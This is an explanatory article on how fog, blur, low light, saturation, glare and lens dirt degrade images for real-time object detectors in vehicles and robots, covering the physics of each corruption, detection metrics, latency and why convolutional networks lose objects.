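# Fog, Blur and Brightness Changes as a Threat to Real-Time Computer Vision

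## What natural corruptions are and where they enter a vision system

Computer vision extracts information from images. In a driver-assistance system or a factory robot, it has to work in real time. A camera sends a steady stream of frames to a neural network (a program trained on labelled example images instead of programmed with hand-written rules), which names and locates the objects in each frame. A control program then uses this information to steer, brake or grip.

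A natural corruption is a loss of image quality caused by weather, light, motion, optics or electronics, rather than by a deliberate attempt to fool the network. Common examples are fog over a motorway, glare when a car leaves a tunnel into low sun, and the blur of a box moving quickly past a warehouse camera. For factory floors, *CorrGAN* (Haque, Budnik and Yang, 2022) lists steam from sanitising equipment, disinfectant fog, smoke and changing light. A person can often still tell what such an image shows, while the network misses the object or mislabels it.

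### From the scene to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car, light bounces off her coat, passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens, and falls on the camera's sensor. The sensor collects light for a short time, called the exposure, and converts the amount at each pixel into a number. An image signal processor turns these numbers into a colour picture, suppresses noise, balances the colours, adjusts the brightness and often compresses the result. A cable or data bus carries the picture to the computer that runs the network.

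Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, identify four stages at which an image can degrade: the environment (through fog, for example), the sensor and its optics (sensor noise), image processing (a wrong colour balance), and data transfer through the system (a faulty circuit board). The stage is not always obvious from the picture. A badly focused lens, movement during the exposure and an overly strong noise filter all produce what looks like blur, and Becker and colleagues argue that a detector that copes with one kind may still fail on another.

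The network then turns the picture into a list of objects. A tracker links these objects from frame to frame to work out the pedestrian's path and speed. In a typical self-driving car, as Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, software then finds the free space, plans a short trajectory through it as a series of waypoints, and translates the trajectory into commands for throttle, steering and brakes. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer whose trajectory has 50 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering the next five seconds. In a robot arm, the last steps are choosing a grasp point and commanding the gripper to close.

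In a car that relies on cameras alone, that list is the planner's only source of information about the road. If the pedestrian is missing from it, the planner receives nothing that would make it brake for them. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a 2026 comparison of the two designs, makes the general point that perception errors carry through into planning and control. Other sensors can stop this from happening, and manufacturers differ in how far they use them. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar (a laser rangefinder) for Tesla, compared with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's robotaxi.

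Some newer systems skip the object list and use one network to compute a trajectory directly from sensor data. The computer that Saito and colleagues describe runs both designs in parallel. In normal operation, the car follows the single network's trajectory, while the conventional chain checks it against the route and the traffic rules. Both designs use the same early stage of image analysis, so a corrupted image reaches both.

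### What the network puts out

The simplest vision network is a classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines classification as predicting which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to. Given a photograph, a classifier scores every category it has learned and returns the one with the highest score. It does not give the object's position, so it is of little use for a street with several cars and a cyclist.

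An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the box a class, such as "person" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector first produces many more candidate boxes than there are objects, most of them with very low scores. Engineers therefore set a confidence threshold, and the software sends boxes that score above it to the tracker and discards the rest.

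In a hypothetical detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian's box scores 0.81 in clear air and is passed to the tracker. In fog, the network still draws the box in the right place but scores it only 0.43, so the tracker never receives it. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would recover the pedestrian but also let through a shadow that scored 0.42.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off between missed objects and false alarms on real traffic photographs. They varied only the threshold of the YOLOv8x detector, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses within the limit in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Results were much worse at night. With a threshold chosen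 on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects after dark. Night thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, probably too many for a planner to act on. The study is small and part of its proposed method is still a plan, but the completed measurements show that changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without improving the detector.

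Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *CAppleNet* (2026) describes a fruit-sorting line where a detector finds each apple's stem cavity so that a machine can turn the fruit the right way up. A missed cavity means a failed turn, which is worse than a false detection, so the threshold is a low 0.15. On a second set of the project's images, a threshold near 0.34 gave the best balance of misses and false alarms, which suggests how much the ideal value can change even without fog. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.9 to count people in thermal images.

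To compare detectors without committing to one threshold, researchers use mean average precision, or mAP. The calculation runs as follows.

1. A detected box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a hand-drawn reference box closely enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU): the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.
2. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP counts correct detections and FP false ones. Recall is the share of real objects found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN counts the misses.
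3. As the threshold falls from 1 towards 0, recall rises and precision tends to drop. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for that class.
4. The mean over all classes is the mAP. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the usual practice is to repeat the calculation for ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and average the results.

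Researchers usually quote the score out of 100. YOLO26 is a recent member of the same family, and its developers report scores from 40.9 for the smallest version to 57.5 for the largest on COCO's uncorrupted photographs (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026).

One mAP figure thus combines missed objects, false detections and box accuracy, but it does not show how the detector behaves at the one threshold a vehicle will use. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that evaluation uses a range of thresholds, whereas deployment requires a fixed one, such as 0.5. Benchmarks may also count boxes that no vehicle would act on. *RF-DETR* (2025), for example, evaluates detectors with a cut-off of 0.01. For pedestrians, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) warns that scores averaged over many thresholds give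 too little weight to the range that matters for safety. A ten-point fall in mAP under fog is therefore good evidence of damage, but it does not translate directly into a number of missed pedestrians.

### The deadline

A system is real-time if its output must arrive before the machine has to act on it, so a correct answer that arrives too late counts as wrong. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame about every 33 milliseconds. *Chanakya* (2021) describes the traditional rule that the network must finish processing each frame within that time. A network that needs 50 ms per frame has to skip frames or work through an ever longer queue.

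Current detectors meet this rule easily on suitable hardware. Jocher and colleagues measured 1.7 to 11.8 ms per image for YOLO26 on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. But the network causes only part of the delay between the scene and the action. On a robot boat that collects floating waste, described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), detection took about 43 ms of the roughly 250 ms needed for the whole perception chain. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports 30.1 ms for processing and a further 50 to 100 ms of delay inside the camera and its USB connection.

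Saito and colleagues' production computer shows how the two kinds of time limit fit together. Its cameras deliver a frame every 33 ms. The main chain starts a new pass every 100 ms, and each software stage must finish within that time. A frame takes 296 ms on average from shutter to finished plan, against a limit of 350 ms, so several frames are in progress at once, at different stages. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 3.3 metres in 296 ms. For the same speed, the 2026 comparison of modular and end-to-end designs gives a far stricter limit of under 90 ms for a control signal, in which the car travels one metre. The deadline depends on the vehicle, its speed, where it drives, and where the engineers start and stop the clock.

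Delay makes perception less accurate even in perfect weather, because objects move while the computer processes each frame. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, tested this on city driving video. They compared the detector's most recent boxes with the objects' current positions, rather than with the frame the detector had processed. Average precision fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking, forecasting each object's movement and better scheduling raised it to 17.8, and simulated unlimited hardware raised it only to 20.3. These figures are for 2020 detectors. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that the task becomes much easier once a detector finishes each frame before the next arrives.

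Any step that cleans or checks a corrupted image leaves less time to analyze it before the deadline. Waiting for a better frame helps only against brief disturbances. A flash of glare may be gone in a few frames, but a minute of fog lasts 1,800 frames at 30 frames per second.

### Corruption, shift and attack

Three related terms need to be distinguished from natural corruption. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the images a network learned from and those it receives in use. Machine learning classically assumes that both come from the same probability distribution, so that P(*x*, *y*), the joint probability of an image *x* and its correct label *y*, is the same in training and in use. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that real applications often violate this assumption, and they name changing weather and different camera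 setups as causes in driving. For example, a detector trained on summer streets in California may have to work through a winter in Oslo.

Corruption and shift can occur together, but either can occur without the other. Fog is both if the training images contained little of it. A carnival procession in bright sunshine, which Houben and colleagues mention as an event that could mislead a self-driving car, is a shift with no loss of image quality. A network trained on thousands of foggy photographs faces no shift on a foggy morning, but the fog still hides part of the scene.

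An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose. NIST's glossary describes it as a modified sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour in a deployed model. In image research, the alteration typically comes from an optimisation procedure in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels, each time in the direction that pushes the network towards the wrong answer. For example, a phone's photo album might file a cat photo under "dogs" after someone adds a faint calculated pattern to its pixels, even though the photo looks unchanged to its owner.

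That trick requires access to the image file. An adversarial patch works in the physical scene instead. The attacker optimises a pattern against a network, prints it and places it in the camera's view. In the original demonstration, described in *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the fruit, the same classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

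An attack is intentional, unlike a natural corruption, but the image alone may not show which one occurred. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a classifier mistook a 30 km/h limit for 80 km/h after researchers had bounced sunlight onto the sign with a round mirror. If a shop window had reflected the same patch of light, it would have been a natural corruption. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, snow, fog and lighting as environmental factors that can strengthen or mask an attack, and do not list them as attacks.

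### The claim in dispute

Much of the research on fooling neural networks concerns deliberate attacks. In 2022, Haque and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas and Siemens argued that natural corruptions can be the larger threat to real-time systems, because an attacker has to get a printed image in front of a live camera, whereas fog occurs on its own. Whether they are right depends on how often cameras in service encounter each hazard and how many objects a perception system misses as a result.

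## How fog, blur and brightness changes alter the image

### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets near the ground that scatter light. When a car's camera views a pedestrian through fog, the droplets scatter away some of the light coming from her, so her image is dimmer. They also scatter daylight into the lens, which adds a pale haze over her image. Both effects increase with her distance from the camera.

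The standard description is Koschmieder's law, which Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use to add fog to clear photographs:

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*·(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*β*·*d*)

- *I* is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image.
- *J* is the brightness that the same pixel would have in clear air.
- *t*, the transmission, is the share of the object's light that gets through to the camera, from 0 to 1.
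- *A*, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself where it is too deep to see through.
- *d* is the distance from the camera to the object in metres.
- *β*, the attenuation coefficient, expresses how thick the fog is, per metre.

The first term is the object's own light, weakened by the fog, and the second is the veil. The veil is equally bright at two neighbouring points at the same distance, such as the coat and the road beside it. Subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the veil and leaves (*J*₁ − *J*₂)·*t*. The transmission *t* is therefore also the share of the original contrast that remains.

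Drivers and weather services describe fog by its visibility. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) defines visibility as the greatest distance at which *t* is at least 0.05, which is 2.996/*β*, or roughly 3/*β*. By the official definition, fog begins when visibility drops below 1 km, so *β* is at least 0.003 per metre. A *β* of 0.02 per metre gives a visibility of about 150 m. In such fog, an object 50 m away keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of its contrast, and one 100 m away keeps exp(−2), or 14%.

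The table applies this to a dark coat and a grey road in an 8-bit image, where 0 is black and 255 is white. The atmospheric light is set at 204.

| | Clear air | Fog, 50 m away | Fog, 100 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 25 | 138 | 180 |
| Road | 127 | 176 | 194 |
| Difference | 102 | 38 | 14 |

At 100 m, the coat is no longer dark at all. It is a light grey, only slightly darker than the road.

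The value of 204, or 0.8 of full brightness, is realistic. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two collections and found average atmospheric light of about 0.64 in one and 0.86 in the other. The red, green and blue values were almost equal, though blue was slightly higher in the brighter collection. Fog looks grey because its droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally, whereas the much smaller molecules of clear air scatter mostly blue.

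The equation assumes one *β* for the whole scene, although real fog is often patchy. It also assumes one value of *A*, which, as *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* points out, generally holds only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps make some parts of the fog much brighter than others.

### Motion blur and defocus

Each picture is an average of the sharp images that fell on the sensor during the exposure. *SloMoDeblur* (2025) describes a collection of blurred photographs made by averaging 30 successive frames of high-speed video to imitate a 1/8-second exposure.

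The length of the streak follows from the geometry of a pinhole camera. *Depth-Aware Image Compositing Model for Parallax Camera Motion Blur* (Torres and Kämäräinen, 2023) sets out this geometry for a moving camera and a still scene, and the same steps work for a moving object.

1. During an exposure of *T* seconds, an object crossing the view at *v* metres per second covers *v*·*T* metres.
2. If the object is *d* metres away and the lens has focal length *F*, its image on the sensor shifts by *F*·*v*·*T*/*d*.
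3. Dividing by the width of one pixel converts this shift to pixels. Engineers usually divide the focal length by the pixel width at the start and call the result *f*, the focal length in pixels.

The blur length is *b* = *f*·*v*·*T*/*d*. A 4 mm lens over pixels 0.004 mm wide has a focal length *f* of 1,000 pixels. If a van crosses a junction at a distance *d* of 10 m and a speed *v* of 10 m/s, and the exposure time *T* is 10 ms, the blur is 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 / 10 = 10 pixels long.

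At 40 m, the streak shrinks to 2.5 pixels, but the van is no easier to recognise because everything on it shrinks at the same rate. Letters 10 cm wide on its side span 10 pixels at 10 m and 2.5 pixels at 40 m, so at both distances the streak is as long as a letter is wide.

Streaks in real traffic can be much longer. For *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring*, Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024) filmed cars from 10 to 20 m away on roads with a 70 km/h limit. They used two synchronised cameras, one with a very short exposure and the other with a longer exposure. The longer exposure blurred the number plates over 20 to 50 pixels, in crops only 224 pixels wide.

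The formula gives the worst case, when motion is parallel to the image plane, as *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) notes for vehicle cameras. A forward-facing camera on a car driving straight ahead produces less blur. Objects in the middle of the image hardly move, while those near the edges streak outwards. At the same speed, exposure and distance as in the example, a parked car 3 m to the side streaks by about 3 pixels. Blur from camera rotation does not depend on distance. If a pothole tilts the camera by half a degree during the exposure, the whole image shifts by about 9 pixels.

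Defocus blurs an image even when nothing moves. A lens focuses sharply at one distance and spreads a point at any other distance into a small disc. The disc grows with the width of the aperture, the opening that admits light. For a camera focused on the far distance, the disc's diameter in pixels is the aperture width times *f*, divided by the distance to the object. With a 2 mm aperture and the lens from the earlier example, a pedestrian 10 m away blurs by only 0.2 pixels, too little to notice. If the same camera is mounted on a robot's gripper, a box 20 cm away blurs by 10 pixels. Distant objects also lose focus if heat or a knock moves the lens. At this aperture, a shift of 0.02 mm spreads every distant point over 2.5 pixels.

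### Noise and blur in low light

The brightness of a pixel depends on the light that reaches it, the exposure time and the gain, which is the electronic amplification of the signal. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025) models it as the product of the three. When the light fades, the camera has to lengthen the exposure, raise the gain or, if its aperture is adjustable, open it wider to keep the picture bright. According to *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a longer exposure adds motion blur, a higher gain adds noise, and a wider aperture narrows the range of distances in focus.

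Noise is random variation between pixels that should have the same value. Part of it comes from light itself, which arrives as separate photons at irregular intervals. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, from one frame to the next. With 100 photons, it varies by about 10, or 10%. The sensor's electronics add further noise that does not depend on the light. Yan and colleagues combine the two in one formula for the variance σ² (the average squared deviation) of a pixel value *I*:

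σ² = (*G*/*G*₀)·σₚ²·*I* + (*G*/*G*₀)²·σᵣ²

Here *G* is the gain, *G*₀ is the gain at which the researchers calibrated the camera, and σₚ and σᵣ are the measured strengths of the photon noise and the electronic noise.

Suppose dusk leaves a quarter of the daylight, and the camera was using an exposure of 5 ms, which blurs the crossing van by 5 pixels. The camera can quadruple the exposure to 20 ms, which increases the blur to 20 pixels. Or it can keep the exposure and quadruple the gain, which leaves the blur unchanged but, by the formula, doubles the photon noise and quadruples the electronic noise. Most cameras combine the two. At 30 frames per second, the exposure cannot exceed 33 ms, so in deep darkness the camera also has to raise the gain.

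Yan and colleagues tested both side effects, noise and motion blur, in a driving simulator. With realistic levels of each, a detector using a camera with small pixels scored an mAP of 31.8. The score fell to 23.4 with twenty times the noise and to 27.1 with four times the motion blur. With a second camera whose pixels had nearly six times the area, the score started lower, at 28.9, but fell only 1.3 points at twenty times the noise, probably because each pixel caught more light. The researchers trained the detector together with the exposure control, so an off-the-shelf detector would probably lose more.

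### Saturation and the tunnel exit

Too much light destroys information more completely than too little. Each pixel has a maximum value, 255 in an 8-bit image, and more light can't raise it further. If a white lorry, the sky behind it and the sunlit road all reach 255, no later processing can separate them, because the camera didn't record the difference.

A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record. It is measured in decibels, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten. An 8-bit image covers 48 dB, or about 250 to 1. The scene at a tunnel exit can span 120 dB, or a million to one. At any exposure, either the tunnel walls turn black or the road outside turns white.

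*Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built self-driving car that correctly detected green traffic lights beyond a short, 10 m tunnel before entering it. Inside, the camera's automatic exposure brightened the image to suit the dark walls and overexposed everything outside. The traffic-light detector then made errors, and the car slowed down unnecessarily.

Automatic exposure also always lags behind sudden changes in brightness, because it corrects each frame using the brightness of the previous frame or frames. Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026), in *Bracketing Shows the Way*, measured this delay by driving a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car out of a tunnel, from 30 lux into daylight of 80,000 lux, almost 2,700 times brighter. The car reached only 4.3 m/s, so they slowed the camera to 4 frames per second to imitate traffic at 32 m/s. The car then moved as far between frames as a full-sized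 car at 32 m/s would with a camera running at 30 frames per second.

At the tunnel exit, the picture turned almost completely white for about a second, or about four frames. If a normal camera needed the same number of frames to recover, it would lose the picture for a little over a tenth of a second, during which a car at 32 m/s travels roughly 4 m. At lower simulated speeds, the camera had more frames to adapt, and the whiteout largely disappeared. Driving into the tunnel caused no comparable failure because the light faded more gradually.

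The experiment tested only whether the car could keep track of its own position, but a detector couldn't find objects in a white frame either, because none are visible.

Stored photographs are of limited use for studying this delay. They can include overexposed frames, but they cannot show how a different exposure control would have handled the same scene, because each exposure decision changes the pictures that follow. For *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021), researchers therefore drove a test car 18 times through tunnels in Toronto and London, Ontario.

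A badly chosen exposure also harms detection outside tunnels. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) compared exposures from 12 milliseconds to 12 microseconds in simulated street scenes and found that exposure time strongly affected how precisely a network detected cars.

### Glare, dirt and water on the lens

Glare is stray light inside the camera. Some of the light from a low sun or a headlamp bounces between the glass surfaces, or scatters off scratches and imperfect coatings, and lands on the wrong part of the sensor. Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of glare in *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*. Lens flare appears as distinct spots and streaks around a bright source, while veiling glare is a diffuse haze that lowers contrast over a wide area.

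Veiling glare looks a lot like fog, and Qian and colleagues model it in a similar way, by multiplying the clean image by a transmission and adding light. With fog, both terms depend on the distance to the object, but with glare they depend only on the position in the picture, because the scattering happens in the lens. A cyclist 5 m away therefore disappears as easily as one 50 m away if both are in front of the sun. Qian and colleagues found that software for removing fog works poorly on glare for this reason. Their experiments used simple, cheap lenses, which suffer more from glare than a good car camera should.

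Glare and saturation make each other worse. If stray light adds 150 to the pixel values of the coat and the road from the fog example, the coat rises from 25 to 175. The road would reach 277 but stops at 255, so the difference between them shrinks from 102 to 80. Automatic exposure may then darken the whole frame to bring the bright area back into range, which also darkens objects in the shade.

Glare from flashing emergency lights can disrupt object detection. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with police-style lights, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four common detectors on the video. Confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but with them on, the scores of three detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD) fluctuated with the flashes and at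 times fell below 0.4, under the usual threshold of 0.5. In one frame, SSD's score was 0.03, compared with 0.98 without the lights. The effect was strongest in the dark. Feldman and colleagues could not test Tesla's own detector because they had no access to it, and they warn that it may behave differently.

Dirt and water degrade the image locally. Becker and colleagues classify obstruction separately from blur and weather. A speck on the windscreen is far too close to the camera to be in focus. If it is 1 mm wide and sits 5 cm in front of the 2 mm aperture from the defocus example, it blocks at most a quarter of the light to any pixel and appears as a faint smudge about 60 pixels across. A thick splash of mud wider than the aperture can black out part of the view. A water drop bends light like a small lens, so the part of the scene behind it looks warped and blurred. Dirt stays in the same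 place in the image from frame to frame while the scene moves behind it, until rain or a wiper removes it.

### Why simulated corruptions need scene depth

Researchers rarely have photographs of the same street in both sunshine and fog with every car in the same place, so they usually corrupt clear photographs by computer. The easiest way is to apply one filter to the whole picture, adding the same haze or blur at every pixel.

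Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. With a *β* of 0.02, a car 5 m away keeps 90% of its contrast and a car 100 m away keeps 14%. A uniform veil that leaves 37% everywhere is right only at 50 m. It makes nearer objects too hard to see and more distant ones too easy, so a detector's score on such images may be too high or too low. Uniform blur has a similar fault when the camera moves sideways. Torres and Kämäräinen show that it is accurate only if the scene is flat or far away. Most scenes are far enough away for a hand-held camera that shakes by a few millimetres, but not for a camera looking out of the side of a moving car, where a lamp post at the kerb streaks much further than the houses behind it.

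In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) first work out how far away each pixel is. Most of the 20 corruptions in their set, 3D Common Corruptions, use this depth information.

- For fog, the program puts each pixel's distance into the scattering equation, so the veil thickens towards the horizon.
- For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space and moves a virtual camera through it. It renders a view at each step, fills the gaps that open up behind objects, and combines the views.
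- For defocus, it cuts the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to how far it lies from the chosen focus, and puts the layers back together.

Simulating lighting changes such as a camera flash or a cast shadow requires a full three-dimensional model of the scene. The program simulates low-light noise without depth information by darkening the image and adding photon and electronic noise.

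If a photograph has no depth measurements, a second network can estimate the distances. Kar and colleagues tested this on 1,280 corrupted images. A network's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The effect of a depth error on fog depends heavily on where in the image the error occurs. Mohamed and Huang compared a method that fills in the gaps between laser measurements with one that estimates depth from the photograph alone. Within 120 m, the laser-based method had a typical error of 1.9 m, compared with 3.9 m for the other. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, even a 4 m error changes the transmission by only about 8%. But the laser-based method placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, because a laser gets no echo from it. At that distance, by the fog equation, the sky would keep about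 40% of its original appearance and show blue through fog that should hide it completely. The other method placed the sky more than 2 km away, which is wrong but harmless, because fog hides everything at that distance.

The thickness setting, *β*, is also easy to misread because it has a physical meaning only if distances are in metres. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) notes that one well-known collection uses values up to 0.02, while another study, with depth on an arbitrary scale, uses 2 to 4. Stating the visibility avoids this confusion, as *SynFog* (2024) does by matching its *β* values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 to 600, 300 and 150 m. Even when visibility is given, studies describe it differently. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) calls a visibility of 300 to 500 m heavy fog, whereas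 Mohamed and Huang regard anything above 300 m as a mild haze that ordinary cameras can handle. At 300 m visibility, a person 50 m away still keeps 61% of their contrast, which supports the second description for city driving.

There is good evidence that using depth makes simulated defocus more realistic, but the evidence for other corruptions is weaker. Kar and colleagues made 200 out-of-focus images with their own depth-based method and again with Adobe After Effects, a professional effects program. A network that estimates which way surfaces face made similar errors on both versions, with a correlation of 0.80. A uniform defocus filter matched the professional version much less well. However, this test compared only simulations, used computer-generated indoor scenes, and did not include fog. Kar and colleagues also found similar general trends when they tested image classifiers on the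 older uniform filters and on their own corruptions, although some training methods that helped a lot against the uniform filters helped less against the depth-based corruptions.

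## Why a network misreads an image that a person can still read

In the earlier fog example, a pedestrian in a dark coat 50 m away keeps 37% of her contrast with the road. A driver looking toward her can probably still see her, but a detector may miss her because its calculations depend on the size of the numbers it receives, which the fog changes.

### From changed pixels to a missing object

Many fast detectors are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN begins with small filters, each a grid of learned weights, often three by three. The software slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the weights and adds up the results. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives a large number at an edge and a number near zero on an even surface. These numbers form a grid called a feature map. Later layers combine feature maps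 to detect larger patterns, such as a sleeve or a leg, and eventually a person.

Between these layers, most CNNs apply batch normalisation, which rescales every value *z* in a feature map to (*z* − *μ*)/*σ*. During training, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that map over the current batch of images. After training, the network uses fixed values of *μ* and *σ* stored from the training images. It often then sets all negative values to zero. The last layers add up the remaining values into a score for each class, which the detector converts to a confidence.

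The table shows how an imaginary network with a single edge filter processes the coat. The filter responses come from the fog example above, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Clear air | Fog, stored statistics | Fog, statistics measured in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response (road minus coat) | 102 | 38 | 38 |
| *μ* and *σ* | 42 and 30 | 42 and 30 | 15.5 and 11 |
| Normalised response | 2.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
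| After setting negatives to zero | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Class score (0.87 × response − 0.3) | 1.44 | −0.30 | 1.44 |
| Confidence, 1/(1 + exp(−score)) | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

As in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, the detector drops the pedestrian in fog. The fog removes 63% of the edge, and the network loses the rest when it subtracts the stored average of 42 from the response of 38 and sets the negative result to zero.

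In the last column, the network uses the mean and standard deviation of foggy images instead, and it detects the pedestrian again with the original confidence. The edge was still in the image, but the network had scaled it with the wrong values. This column assumes that everything in the scene is 50 m away. A real street has objects at many distances, so no single mean and standard deviation would fit them all.

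### Why small and distant objects disappear first

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and distant objects are also easier to misread because they cover fewer pixels. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in the blur examples, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide measures 170 by 50 pixels at 10 m, but only 17 by 5 pixels at 100 m.

Averaging over many pixels reduces random noise. If the noise is 10 brightness levels per pixel, the average over the 8,500 pixels of a pedestrian 10 m away is uncertain by only 0.1 levels, and the average over her 85 pixels at 100 m by 1.1. In the same fog, her contrast with the road falls from 84 levels at 10 m to 14 at 100 m, so it is about 770 times the remaining noise at 10 m and 13 times at 100 m. The contrast at 100 m is still enough to show that something dark is there, but a leg is only a pixel or two wide, so the network has little detail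 to distinguish a person from a post.

Some kinds of blur smear objects by the same number of pixels at any distance. If a pothole jolts the camera and shifts the whole image by 9 pixels, the blur covers 5% of a nearby pedestrian's height but half of a distant pedestrian's height.

The network's design adds to the problem. Many detectors shrink the image in stages, and the finest grid on which they place boxes often has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels. The near pedestrian covers more than 100 cells, so the network can lose several and still find her, but the distant one covers only one or two. Small objects also tend to score lower even in clear air, so a smaller drop takes them below the threshold.

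### When the stored statistics no longer fit

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports a real experiment that corresponds to the last column of the table. The experiment tested ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean test photographs correctly, but it scored 39.2% on ImageNet-C, which contains copies of those photographs, each altered by one of 15 simulated corruptions at one of five strengths.

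The researchers then recalculated *μ* and *σ* from the corrupted images, separately for each corruption and strength. They used no labels and did not change the network's weights. Accuracy rose to 50.7%, or to 48.6% with batches of only eight images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports a large gain from the same correction.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifts in mean and variance explain most of the damage. They found that the size of the shift closely predicts the error rate within each family of corruptions, such as noise or blur. These shifts are clearly one cause, but correcting them recovered only 11.5 of the roughly 37 percentage points that ResNet-50 had lost.

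Removing batch normalisation does not solve the problem. Versions of ResNet-50 without it made slightly fewer errors on corrupted images than the ordinary version, but more than the corrected version. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these networks' internal values also shift, but that the shift is harder to correct because no stored mean and variance reveal it.

The correction also works only if the corruption stays the same from image to image. When the researchers shuffled all corruptions and strengths together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adapting the statistics during use may therefore help with lasting fog, but probably not with a flash of glare.

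Training on far more varied images can remove the mismatch. Recalculating the statistics made almost no difference for a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs.

### Fine detail and broad changes

Corruptions differ in which spatial frequencies they disturb. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The gradual change from a bright sky to a dark road has a low frequency, while the weave of a coat has a high one. Blur removes high frequencies. Random noise adds many high frequencies to a photograph that contains mostly low ones. Fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

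In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested which frequencies disturb a network by adding faint stripes of a single frequency to test photographs and measuring the error rate. They repeated this with coarser and finer stripes in different directions, always at the same strength, and plotted the errors as a map. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

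Researchers trained networks on heavily filtered photographs to see how much each part of the spectrum helps with classification. With only low frequencies, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but the network still classified more than 30% of them correctly. With only high frequencies, the photographs were almost invisible to people, yet accuracy was above 50%. A network can evidently use fine detail that people never notice, and it loses that evidence if blur removes the detail.

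Training on noisy images makes a network rely more on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on images with simulated photon noise, but lowered it from 90% to 72% on foggy images and from 82% to 57% on low-contrast images.

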